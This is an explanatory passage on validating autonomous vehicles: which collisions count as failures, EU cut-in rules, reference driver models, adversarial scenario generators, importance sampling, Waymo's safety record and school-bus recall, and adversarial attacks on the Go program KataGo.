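*Physical possibility* rules out motions that no real road user could make, such as a van jumping sideways into the next lane. Few people object to this limit, and a tester can check it by comparing each vehicle's acceleration with what its tyres allow.

*Plausibility* rules out behaviour that is possible but nobody need expect, such as a lorry driver reversing at full speed down a motorway. The European Commission requires driverless vehicles to cope with all "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations in their operating conditions. It adds that the values used for such scenarios should not be limited to those already in databases, so a tester may use values beyond any on record.

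An *avoidability* criterion excludes crashes that no driver could have prevented from the failures, but whether a crash was avoidable depends on when the test starts. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 5 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. No brakes can prevent that collision, but a car that had slowed to 15 km/h before reaching the van could have stopped in about half that distance. The collision therefore counts as unavoidable if the test starts with the child's first step, but as a failure to slow down if it starts five seconds earlier.

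The *responsibility* criterion excludes crashes that somebody else should have prevented. A car waiting at a red light might avoid being hit from behind by driving into the junction, but few people would blame it for staying where it was. Mobileye's rule set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), uses this criterion.

Simulation results that Fainekos summarises show that a car's collisions can be a poor guide to its responsibility. In 1,000 scenarios from a search aimed at collisions, the tested car broke a plain collision-avoidance requirement in 60% and the RSS rules in only 23%. In 19 tests it broke the RSS rules without an accident, so a tester who counted only crashes would have missed those violations. A search aimed at RSS violations found them less often, in 16% of 350 scenarios, but Fainekos describes its scenarios as more relevant.

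### Leaving the system a way to succeed

One way to make sure failures in a test are avoidable is to require that the system can always still pass. *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems*, by Badithela, Graebener and colleagues at Caltech, does this for robots that must reach a goal. The test engineer specifies what the robot has to achieve and what the engineer wants to see it do on the way, but the robot is given only the first. A program then places obstacles so that every successful run includes the behaviour the engineer wants to see.

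In their running example, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and may leave by either end. The engineer wants to see it cross two marked cells. If the cells are on opposite sides of the start, the tester can wait until the robot has crossed one, then block the corridor beyond it and leave the other end open. The robot has to turn round, cross the second cell and leave by the open end. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which way the robot will go, because the obstacles depend on what it has done so far.

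To place the obstacles, the program models the test as a network of states joined by possible moves. It removes moves until every remaining route from start to goal includes the required behaviour, while keeping the total flow through those routes as large as possible. The flow is a rough measure of the robot's freedom to make its own decisions. There must also be a route to the goal at every stage of the test, given the obstacles then in place. Otherwise the robot might detect only blocked routes and give up, even though the tester was about to open one. Badithela and colleagues demonstrated the method on a four-legged robot and describe their tester as "not completely adversarial". They suggest using falsification afterwards to find the worst case within a test known to be fair.

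A Caltech thesis chapter, *Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Compositional Testing*, sets a stricter condition. It treats a test as a contract in which the system must meet its requirements as long as the other vehicles follow stated rules of movement. These rules must be strict enough that the system can succeed even against the worst behaviour they permit. In one example, a car must change lanes before the track ends, and the test is complete when it has merged exactly between two test cars. A search program then looks for the most difficult version of the test. In reachability terms, the car starts from a state with a positive value, meaning that it can succeed whatever the other cars do within the rules, so a car that fails has made a mistake somewhere.

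These methods need a model with a manageable number of states, such as a grid. They also judge success by what a planner with complete knowledge could do, but a driver with half a second to decide may not find the same way to avoid the collision. Rules for road vehicles therefore have to specify how quickly the driver reacts and how hard the vehicle brakes.

### The European rule for a cut-in

The European Commission specifies both in a formula. Let $v$ be the closing speed when a slower vehicle cuts in. The *time to collision*, or TTC, is the distance between the vehicles divided by $v$. The automated vehicle must avoid the collision if

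$$\text{TTC} \ge \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, $\rho$ is the time it needs to start an emergency stop, and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full strength. In the earlier example, $\tau$ was the time gap between the cars. For ordinary vehicles, $\beta$ is 6 metres per second squared, $\rho$ is 0.1 seconds and $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds.

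The formula adds up the distances by which the gap shrinks and divides the total by $v$ to get the required time. The gap shrinks by $v\rho$ before braking starts. Treating the gradual build-up of the brakes as a further delay of $\tau/2$, followed by immediate full braking, adds $v\tau/2$ and is out by only about 2 centimetres. Full braking adds $v^2/2\beta$.

At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres per second,

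$$\frac{16.67}{12} + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 \text{ seconds},$$

which corresponds to a distance of 27.3 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, the rule no longer requires the automated vehicle to avoid a collision. It may then switch from avoiding the crash to making it less severe, but only if the maker can show that this is safer for the people involved.

Timing starts when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The rule applies only if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, which excludes a car that suddenly appears from behind a lorry. The requirement holds in all environmental conditions, including bad weather. If the road is too slippery for the assumed braking, the vehicle has to compensate another way, such as by driving more slowly.

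If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, the rule assumes braking of only 2.4 metres per second squared, with a build-up time of 0.12 seconds. This more than doubles the distance at 60 km/h:

| Closing speed | Required TTC, ordinary vehicle | Distance | Required TTC, standing or unbelted passengers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4.0 m | 1.32 s | 7.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13.1 m | 2.47 s | 27.5 m |
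| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 3.63 s | 60.5 m |

A driver who cuts in 40 metres ahead at a closing speed of 60 km/h can therefore rely on a robotaxi to avoid the collision, but not on a driverless bus with standing passengers. The rule assumes gentler braking for the bus so that those passengers are not thrown about. For pedestrians and cyclists, it assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared even when passengers are standing.

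The idealised car in the cut-in example would fail the European rule. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the rule requires it to avoid collisions from a TTC of 1.08 seconds, or 10.8 metres. The car needs 13.3 metres because it takes half a second to react. The rule also covers the case that made the car's margin negative, a gap of 0.6 seconds or 12 metres. The car passed in the example only because the admissible set stopped at 0.8 seconds.

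Other situations have different limits. The vehicle must always avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. In town and on country roads, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h and still meet the requirement.

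The cut-in formula is still in force, unchanged, in the consolidated text of 24 March 2026. The amendment behind that text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), makes an exception for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Such a car must avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path in the direction of driving. No moving car can meet this rule if it is taken literally, because a person can always step out closer than the stopping distance. A maker can come close by having the car drive slowly past places where somebody might step out. With the braking values above, a car needs almost 8 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only half a metre from 5 km/h.

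### Model drivers on the same near-crashes

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, has a similar cut-in rule. The copy on the legal site Lexploria contains the same 0.72-second condition and also requires the other car to keep its speed. The regulation offers manufacturers and authorities two reference driver models as guidance on which collisions a "competent and careful" human could prevent. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared these models with real people.

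The simpler model uses fixed thresholds. It ignores a car in the next lane until that car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Braking reaches 7.6 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds.

The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for driving that isn't cautious enough and one for an imminent crash. If only the first score is above zero, braking rises with it to a comfortable 4 metres per second squared. As the second score rises from 0 to 1, braking increases from 4 to 6. Neither model can steer.

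Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. In each, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the events in a simulator, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model drive instead. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
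|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human, when it braked | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

In the threshold model's three crashes, the other car had moved across unusually fast. A person would react faster in that situation, but the model's delays are fixed. The fuzzy model reacted too readily to small sideways movements. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

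An approval authority guided by the threshold model could excuse collisions that ordinary attentive drivers avoid. One guided by the fuzzy model might classify a crash as preventable only because the model had already slowed for a harmless wobble that a careful driver would have ignored. But the human driver avoided a crash in all 38 events, so no model could have avoided more crashes than the humans did. Olleja and colleagues accept that validation should also include real crashes, which would show the limits of human ability.

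Drivers also differ from one another, so the definition of a competent driver is partly a choice. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) describes new models from the EU project BERTHA that are meant to represent these differences.

### Waymo's attentive human

Waymo compares its software with a more demanding model of a driver. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) call this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk or tired and never looks away from the danger. They concede that no such person exists, since every driver sometimes glances at the controls or reaches for something. The model's reaction times and evasive manoeuvres come from data on real drivers, and it can swerve, unlike the models in the UN regulation.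 In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's surprising move.

The tests cover situations in which another road user does something surprising and Waymo's car must respond urgently. The scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own driving data and its engineers' judgement. Waymo doesn't weight them by how often they occur. It groups them by type of conflict and road user, and requires the software to do at least as well as NIEON in each group at avoiding collisions and serious injuries.

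Kusano and colleagues do not require the software to outperform the model in every scenario, partly because the model has an unfair advantage. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts the model's best result, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. They argue that comparing results by group still prevents a good overall score from hiding poor performance in one group, such as scenarios with cyclists.

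However, the minimum applies to group scores, not to individual encounters. Suppose a group contains 100 equally serious scenarios. The software avoids a crash in five scenarios where NIEON crashes, but crashes in three where NIEON does not. It passes because it does better overall, although an attentive human would have prevented those three crashes. A stricter authority could ask for them to be listed and explained.

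### Searching only for crashes that could have been avoided

Two generators from 2026 try to leave out crashes that a reference driver would have had too. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, built one called CARS. They call a collision attributable to the tested system if it satisfies two conditions:

$$C_{\text{system}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_{\text{reference}} = 0.$$

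Here $C$ is 1 if there is a collision and 0 if there isn't. The program checks the second condition by replaying the attacking car's exact path with a reference driver controlling the tested car.

CARS repeatedly picks the nearby car that poses the greatest threat. A generative model trained on recorded traffic proposes that car's moves, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to create more dangerous encounters. The table gives the share of each generator's collisions that different references would have avoided. The Japanese model is closely related to the UN threshold model. The last column gives the share of time that the attacking car's acceleration or jerk (how quickly its acceleration changes) exceeded physical limits.

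| Generator | Fuzzy Safety Model avoids | Japanese model avoids | RSS avoids | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

More than nine in ten of STRIVE's collisions therefore provide little information about the tested software. With CARS, 73.8% of collisions were avoidable under all three references and 2.2% under none. Whether the remaining 24% count as failures depends on which reference the authority chooses. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting this disagreement instead of a single failure rate.

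The 88.7% figure depends on the Fuzzy Safety Model, which braked earlier than people did in most of the real near-crashes, so a careful human might not have avoided quite as many collisions. The attacker is trained with a reward for closing in on the tested car and hitting it and a penalty for taking too long, but the reward has no separate term for attributability. The improvement seems to come from attacks that build up gradually and leave time to brake. On roundabouts, where steering matters more, the share of collisions that the fuzzy model avoided fell to 57.5%, which may partly be because the reference models can only brake, not steer.

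The other generator, from *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026), uses no human reference. Its neural network estimates the reachability value function, which shows whether the best possible driving could still avoid a crash. At each step, a traffic model ranks 3,969 possible moves for the attacking car by how natural they are, and the program considers only the top 20. It picks the one that brings the cars closest together while leaving the tested car a way out. If none leaves a way out, it picks the one that comes nearest to restoring one.

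Cui and colleagues first had the tested car repeat its recorded drive without reacting, and it collided in 76.1% of the scenarios based on Waymo's public driving data. When a driving program controlled the car instead, it got through 86.5% of the scenarios safely. Without the rule about leaving a way out, the non-reacting car collided more often, in 82.7% of scenarios, but the driving program got through only 52.7% safely. A rival generator, ADV-BMT, caused the most collisions with the non-reacting car, 91.5%, and the driving program got through only 32.4% of its scenarios safely.

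If the driving program succeeds, the collision was avoidable, but a failure doesn't show that it was unavoidable, because the program may have driven badly. The remaining 13.5% of scenarios are therefore not necessarily unfair. A high success rate also doesn't show that a test is hard enough, since easy scenarios would produce one too. The collision rate depends heavily on how plausible the attacker's moves must be. When the attacker could choose from only the ten most natural moves, the first-stage rate dropped from 76.1% to 20.3%, so a tester who sets the plausibility limit too tightly could make almost any car look safe.

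### How good the reference driver should be

Critics object that judging automated cars against a human driver excuses crashes that a machine could prevent. Automated cars can look in all directions at once and start braking much sooner than people. Suppose the driver in the UN threshold model and a vehicle with the values in the EU formula respond to the same cue at a closing speed of 60 km/h. The model driver needs about 42 metres to avoid a collision, and the vehicle needs about 27. An authority that relied on the model driver would excuse every collision in which the cue came with between 27 and 42 metres left, although existing technology could prevent it.

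Critics also point out that some of the excluded collisions kill people, and that the harm is the same even if an attentive human would have hit the person too. NIEON left 16% of the serious-injury risk in the reconstructed fatal crashes, and a test that only requires the software to match NIEON gives a maker little reason to reduce that risk.

Defenders of the human limit reply that no vehicle could pass without some limit on which collisions count as failures. They are right, because an unrestricted tester can create collisions that no vehicle could avoid. But the limit need not be based on human ability. The EU formula bases it on braking and response times, and SaFeR estimates it from the best possible driving. Either can require more than a human could achieve.

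The better argument for a human reference is that a purely physical limit can demand too much. With hindsight, a perfect driver would have slowed down before the other car gave any sign of moving, but a vehicle that always drove that way would be of little use in traffic. Somebody has to decide which signs a driver should act on and how early, and data on careful drivers are a reasonable place to start. The results from the 38 near-crashes suggest that the models in UN Regulation 157 don't yet represent careful drivers well.

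An authority can use different references for different purposes, such as a human model to identify clear failures and a stricter physical limit to find crashes that better equipment would prevent. When a crash is unavoidable, it can still require the system to reduce the impact speed, as the EU already does for pedestrians who step out from behind an obstruction.

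## Failure rates from reweighted tests and from vehicles in service

Once an authority has settled which collisions count as failures, it will usually want to know how often they would happen on the road. The share of failures in a deliberately hard test doesn't measure this, because a high share may only mean that the tester was good at finding hard cases. Random tests drawn from natural traffic do give a rate, but O'Kelly (2021) points out in *Accelerated Risk Assessment And Domain Adaptation For Autonomous Vehicles* that a car's risk gets harder to estimate as the car gets better.

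*Importance sampling* combines the two approaches. The tester runs dangerous scenarios far more often than they naturally occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate.

### Scaling the failures back down

Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the tester runs scenario $s$, and $P(s)$ its natural probability. The failure rate $F$ is the total natural probability of all the scenarios in which the car fails. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(s)$ changes nothing:

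$$F = \sum_{s:\,h(s)<0} P(s) = \sum_{s:\,h(s)<0} q(s)\,\frac{P(s)}{q(s)}.$$

The right-hand side is the average result of a test drawn from $q$, if each failure scores $P(s)/q(s)$ and each pass scores zero. The tester can therefore draw $n$ scenarios from $q$, give each failure the weight $w(s) = P(s)/q(s)$, and estimate the rate as

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,h(s_i)<0} w(s_i).$$

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over repeated campaigns. The tester may choose any $q$ that gives some probability to every failure that can occur naturally.

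Take the grid of 10,000 cut-in cells again, with three bad cells that together account for one in a million natural cut-ins. Suppose the tester suspects the 100 cells with the highest closing speeds and shortest gaps. These cells make up one in 10,000 natural cut-ins and do contain the three bad ones. The tester draws half the tests from the suspect cells and half from the rest, keeping the natural proportions within each group. A failure in the suspect group then has the weight

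$$w = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002.$$

One in 100 tests from that group hits a bad cell, so 10,000 tests produce about 50 failures. The failures' weights add up to 0.01, and dividing that by 10,000 gives the true rate of one in a million.

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. A tester who drew cases at random from natural traffic would need about 50 million tests to be as precise. That is 5,000 times as many, which is exactly how much more often the suspect cells appear in the test than on the road.

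### When the weights mislead

The formula uses the natural probabilities, so any error in them carries over to the estimated failure rate. If the suspect cells really account for one in 1,000 cut-ins, every weight is ten times too small, and so is the estimate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Traffic recordings can only partly limit this error. The larger of the two collections of cut-ins described earlier should contain about 41 events from the suspect cells, which is enough to roughly estimate their combined frequency. The smaller collection should contain about one. A model is still needed to estimate how those events divide between the three bad cells and the other 97.

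A failure that the tester never samples causes a different error. Suppose a fourth bad cell, outside the suspect group, also accounts for one in a million cut-ins, so the true rate is two in a million. The tester still samples outside the group, but a campaign of 10,000 tests has only a 0.5% chance of hitting the cell. In the other 99.5% of campaigns, the estimate stays near one in a million, with the same reassuring standard error of about 14%. If a test hits the cell, that single failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 in a million, 100 times the true rate.

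The estimate is unbiased even here, because the rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates. But an authority that pays for only one campaign will usually get an underestimate. Rare failures with large weights may also help explain why Weng and colleagues got such different results when they repeated an accelerated traffic test.

### From single cut-ins to traffic

In moving traffic, a scenario is a long series of decisions by other drivers, and its weight is the product of the weights of all those decisions. Suppose a driver would naturally swerve at a certain moment with probability 1 in 10,000, and the tester raises this to 1 in 10. If the driver swerves, the run's weight falls by a factor of 1,000. If not, it rises by about 11%, and after 50 such moments without a swerve it has grown to about 190. A crash at the end of that run could dominate the estimate, so testers need to change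 drivers' probabilities only rarely.

In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues repeatedly shifted the test distribution towards scenarios with low margins. On a simulated motorway, their method was 2 to 20 times as fast as random simulation. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) left most simulated traffic natural and changed other drivers' behaviour only at critical moments. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose those changes, using only the moments that mattered for safety as training data. They tested a real car on a track among simulated vehicles and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as in natural traffic. These speed-ups are hard to compare because the possible speed-up is larger when failures are rarer.

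The Autoware tests of 2026 use the same approach. At each step, the program of Liu and colleagues takes every manoeuvre open to each nearby car and multiplies its natural probability by the chance that it would lead to a crash. It adds up these products to give each car a score, then changes the behaviour of only the car with the highest score. If all the scores are zero, it does not change any car's behaviour.

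The tested software is a black box, so the program estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver instead. Manoeuvres that people handle easily but the software doesn't may therefore get little or no extra testing. The text describes the changed car's new behaviour as a weighted average of natural driving and dangerous manoeuvres, but the printed formula wrongly includes only the dangerous part, multiplied by 3,000, so the probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1. Including natural driving keeps every natural manoeuvre possible. Without it, the program would never sample some failures.

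The natural probabilities are also difficult to get right. Drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any crashes. Liu and colleagues make simulated drivers occasionally overlook one of their six nearest neighbours, then adjust how often each kind of human error happens until the mix of crashes resembles the real one. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the records. This is a good match, but the simulation was tuned to crash statistics, so it is weaker evidence about near-misses or about how people drive around an automated car.

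Testing Autoware took about 3,500 simulated laps and 936 hours on cloud servers. This was an easy trial for the method because Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, often enough for ordinary random simulation to measure. The weights would matter far more for a car as safe as the average human driver, which would go about 330,000 miles between crashes. Liu and colleagues describe the acceleration only as "orders of magnitude".

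The reported rate also includes crashes that another driver should have prevented. In roundabouts, for instance, Autoware did not yield to an aggressive driver until the other car was in its path. A tester who counted only crashes for which the system was responsible might exclude some of these and report a lower rate.

### One death in ten million hours

In a footnote to the EU's approval rules, the European Commission suggests an average of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A maker may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

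How much driving without a death would support this figure? If deaths occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below $10^{-7}$, a maker needs

$$e^{-10^{-7}T} \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T \ge 30 \text{ million hours}.$$

This is the sample-size formula for tests without a failure, applied to time. After one death, the required time rises to about 47 million hours. Even a vehicle whose true death rate is a tenth of the target has a 26% chance of at least one death in 30 million hours.

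The EU scheme for small series allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. A fleet of that size, driving 12 hours a day, would take about four and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The software would change many times in those years, so the maker would have to argue that the early hours still count. In practice, evidence before approval that a vehicle type meets such a target has to come largely from simulation, less serious crashes and engineering analysis.

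A car can meet this target and still fail the same regulation's requirements for individual scenarios. Suppose a car always kills a pedestrian in one foreseeable situation that arises once in 100 million hours. It would break the requirement for that scenario every time, but these deaths would add only $10^{-8}$ per hour to the death rate, a tenth of the indicative figure, so the car could still meet the target. A car could also meet the scenario requirements and miss the target, because the rule for pedestrians who step out from behind an obstruction permits some collisions at reduced speed, and enough of those would push the death rate too high.

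Liu and colleagues use separate tests for these purposes. Their tests of individual skills, such as responding to a cut-in, leave out the weights because one collision means failure, however rare the situation. To draw conclusions about untested cases, they assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They also assume that a harder case covers a smaller neighbourhood of similar cases. For cut-ins, they set the chance of a hidden failure in that neighbourhood to zero. Autoware's clean cut-in result extends to untested cut-ins only if this assumption holds, and the irrational failures that Li and colleagues found are a reason to doubt it.

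### The worst of several traffic mixes

*Distributionally robust* evaluation lies between an ordinary failure rate and a minimum. The tester defines a family $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible distributions around the best estimate and reports the highest failure rate that any of them would produce:

$$F_{\text{robust}} = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \Pr_{s \sim Q}[h(s) < 0].$$

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) call the best-estimate distribution "nominal" and the distribution that causes the most trouble "least favourable". They want autonomous systems in fields such as logistics, healthcare and power supply to undergo this kind of stress test, because average performance is a poor guide when rare failures cause most of the damage.

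One simple family contains every distribution in which no cell is more than $k$ times as common as in the best estimate. For the car with three bad cells, the results are:

| Largest allowed increase, $k$ | Worst failure rate | Worst average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 m |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 8 m |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.99 m |
| 1,000,000 | every cut-in | −2 m |

When $k = 1$, the worst failure rate equals the ordinary failure rate. When $k$ is one million, the least favourable distribution contains only bad cells, and the worst average margin equals the true minimum. A tester who has already run an accelerated campaign can recalculate the failure rate for other distributions by changing the weights, without new tests.

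Choosing the family is the hard part. Moving a service to another city may make some situations several times as common. In Waymo's benchmarks, for example, human drivers in San Francisco have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. A family that allowed frequencies to double at most might not cover such a move.

Multiplying frequencies also never adds a situation that the best estimate leaves out, because its frequency stays at zero. Another kind of family allows the scenarios themselves to shift, so it can include new situations, but even a small shift can raise the failure rate sharply. Suppose the time gaps in natural cut-ins may shrink by a hundredth of a second on average. The least favourable distribution could shorten 1% of the gaps by a full second and leave the rest unchanged. If those shorter gaps all fell in bad cells, the failure rate would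 rise from one in a million to one in 100. A promise based on such a family is informative only if the maker publishes the family along with the rate.

### What Waymo's fleet shows

Evidence from a fleet in service needs no traffic model or weights. Through June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the areas where it operates. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three, compared with 58 expected for human drivers) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (183, compared with 1,024).

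Three is a small number, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its being exact. Even at the upper end of the 95% range for such a count, which is just under nine, Waymo would have had about 85% fewer serious crashes. The reduction in injury crashes varies with the kind of crash:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
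| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, which suits its purpose. O'Kelly gives the example of a robotaxi that never causes a crash but is hit from behind every morning at the same junction. Nobody would want to ride in it, even though it would satisfy a rule based on fault.

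The figures come from Waymo itself, but it takes its crashes from federally required reports and publishes a list so that others can repeat the analysis. The human rates are less certain because many crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the human rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, a form of reweighting similar to importance sampling. The adjusted rates still describe average drivers rather than careful ones, since the police records include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

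An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), also favored Waymo, which had 80% fewer injury crashes. The advantage has held as the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. Insurance claims are a useful check because they depend less on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance.

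This is strong evidence of a good average, but it would not by itself establish the EU's indicative figure. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, 271.3 million miles takes about 18 million hours. Establishing the figure would require 30 million hours even if nobody had died.

### Cars that did not wait for school buses

During the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the rule on stopping for school buses. When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the failures to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release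 changed how they predicted what others would do, and afterwards a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as being in the way and drove on.

Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, before that release, so those miles were good evidence of the old software's crash rate but not of the new fault. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had gone back in. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after another incident. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

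A tester could easily have missed this fault even if the test included a school bus. In some cases the car stopped but then moved off too early, so it would have passed a test that ended when it stopped.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and declared a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Schools had counted more cases. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 documented incidents in Austin alone. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were being picked up and dropped off. The incidents did not affect the crash rate because nobody had been hit.

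The update did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This failure was different from the one in the recall report, and a test of the driving software alone would not have found it, so the remote assistant has to be part of the system under test. EU rules already require this for vehicles that depend on remote help, by including failures of that help in the scenarios.

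On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026. That is encouraging, but not every incident leads to a citation. The first known case in 2025 did not, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

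Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do so before it decided on the recall. If Waymo's cars passed stopped buses less often than people do, replacing human drivers with them would still reduce the total number of violations. But Texas law makes no allowance for a lower rate, and the safety of a child crossing in front of the bus depends on what the approaching car does. Millions more miles without a collision would be weak evidence that the fault is gone. Repeated tests with stopped buses, in which the tester varies the position of the bus, the length of the wait and the remote assistant's answers, would be better evidence.

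## Trials against opponents that adapt

Weapons, game-playing programs and software agents that read strangers' emails have opponents who want them to fail, whereas a school bus driver isn't trying to make a robotaxi fail. An opponent can try something, see how the system responds and try something else.

The advantage over a fixed test becomes clear once the maker starts repairing faults. Suppose a car fails in 200 of the 10,000 cut-in cells, and an authority always tests it on the same list, which includes 50 of the failing cells. If the maker repairs only those 50, the car passes the next test without a failure, but it has improved only slightly because it still fails in the other 150. A tester who tries cells in random order now needs about 66 tests on average to find a failure, compared with about 50 before the repair.

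The observed minimum therefore depends on the tester. Let $\hat{m}(T,B)$ be the lowest margin that tester $T$ finds with budget $B$, which could be measured in runs, hours of work or computation. A larger budget or better access to the system can bring $\hat{m}(T,B)$ closer to the true minimum.

### Go programs that lose to a bad player

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence, because the winner is never in dispute and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program explores possible continuations before it plays. "Visits" measure how much it explores per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger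 than the best human players.

The researchers trained an opponent by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could make only legal moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position, both in training and during games, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

The first opponent trained for 20.4 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. After the researchers added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

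A second opponent, trained against the repaired program, exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this opponent took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of what KataGo's own training took. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired program playing without search, and 95.7% of games when that program used 4,096 visits per move. Against the original program, it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

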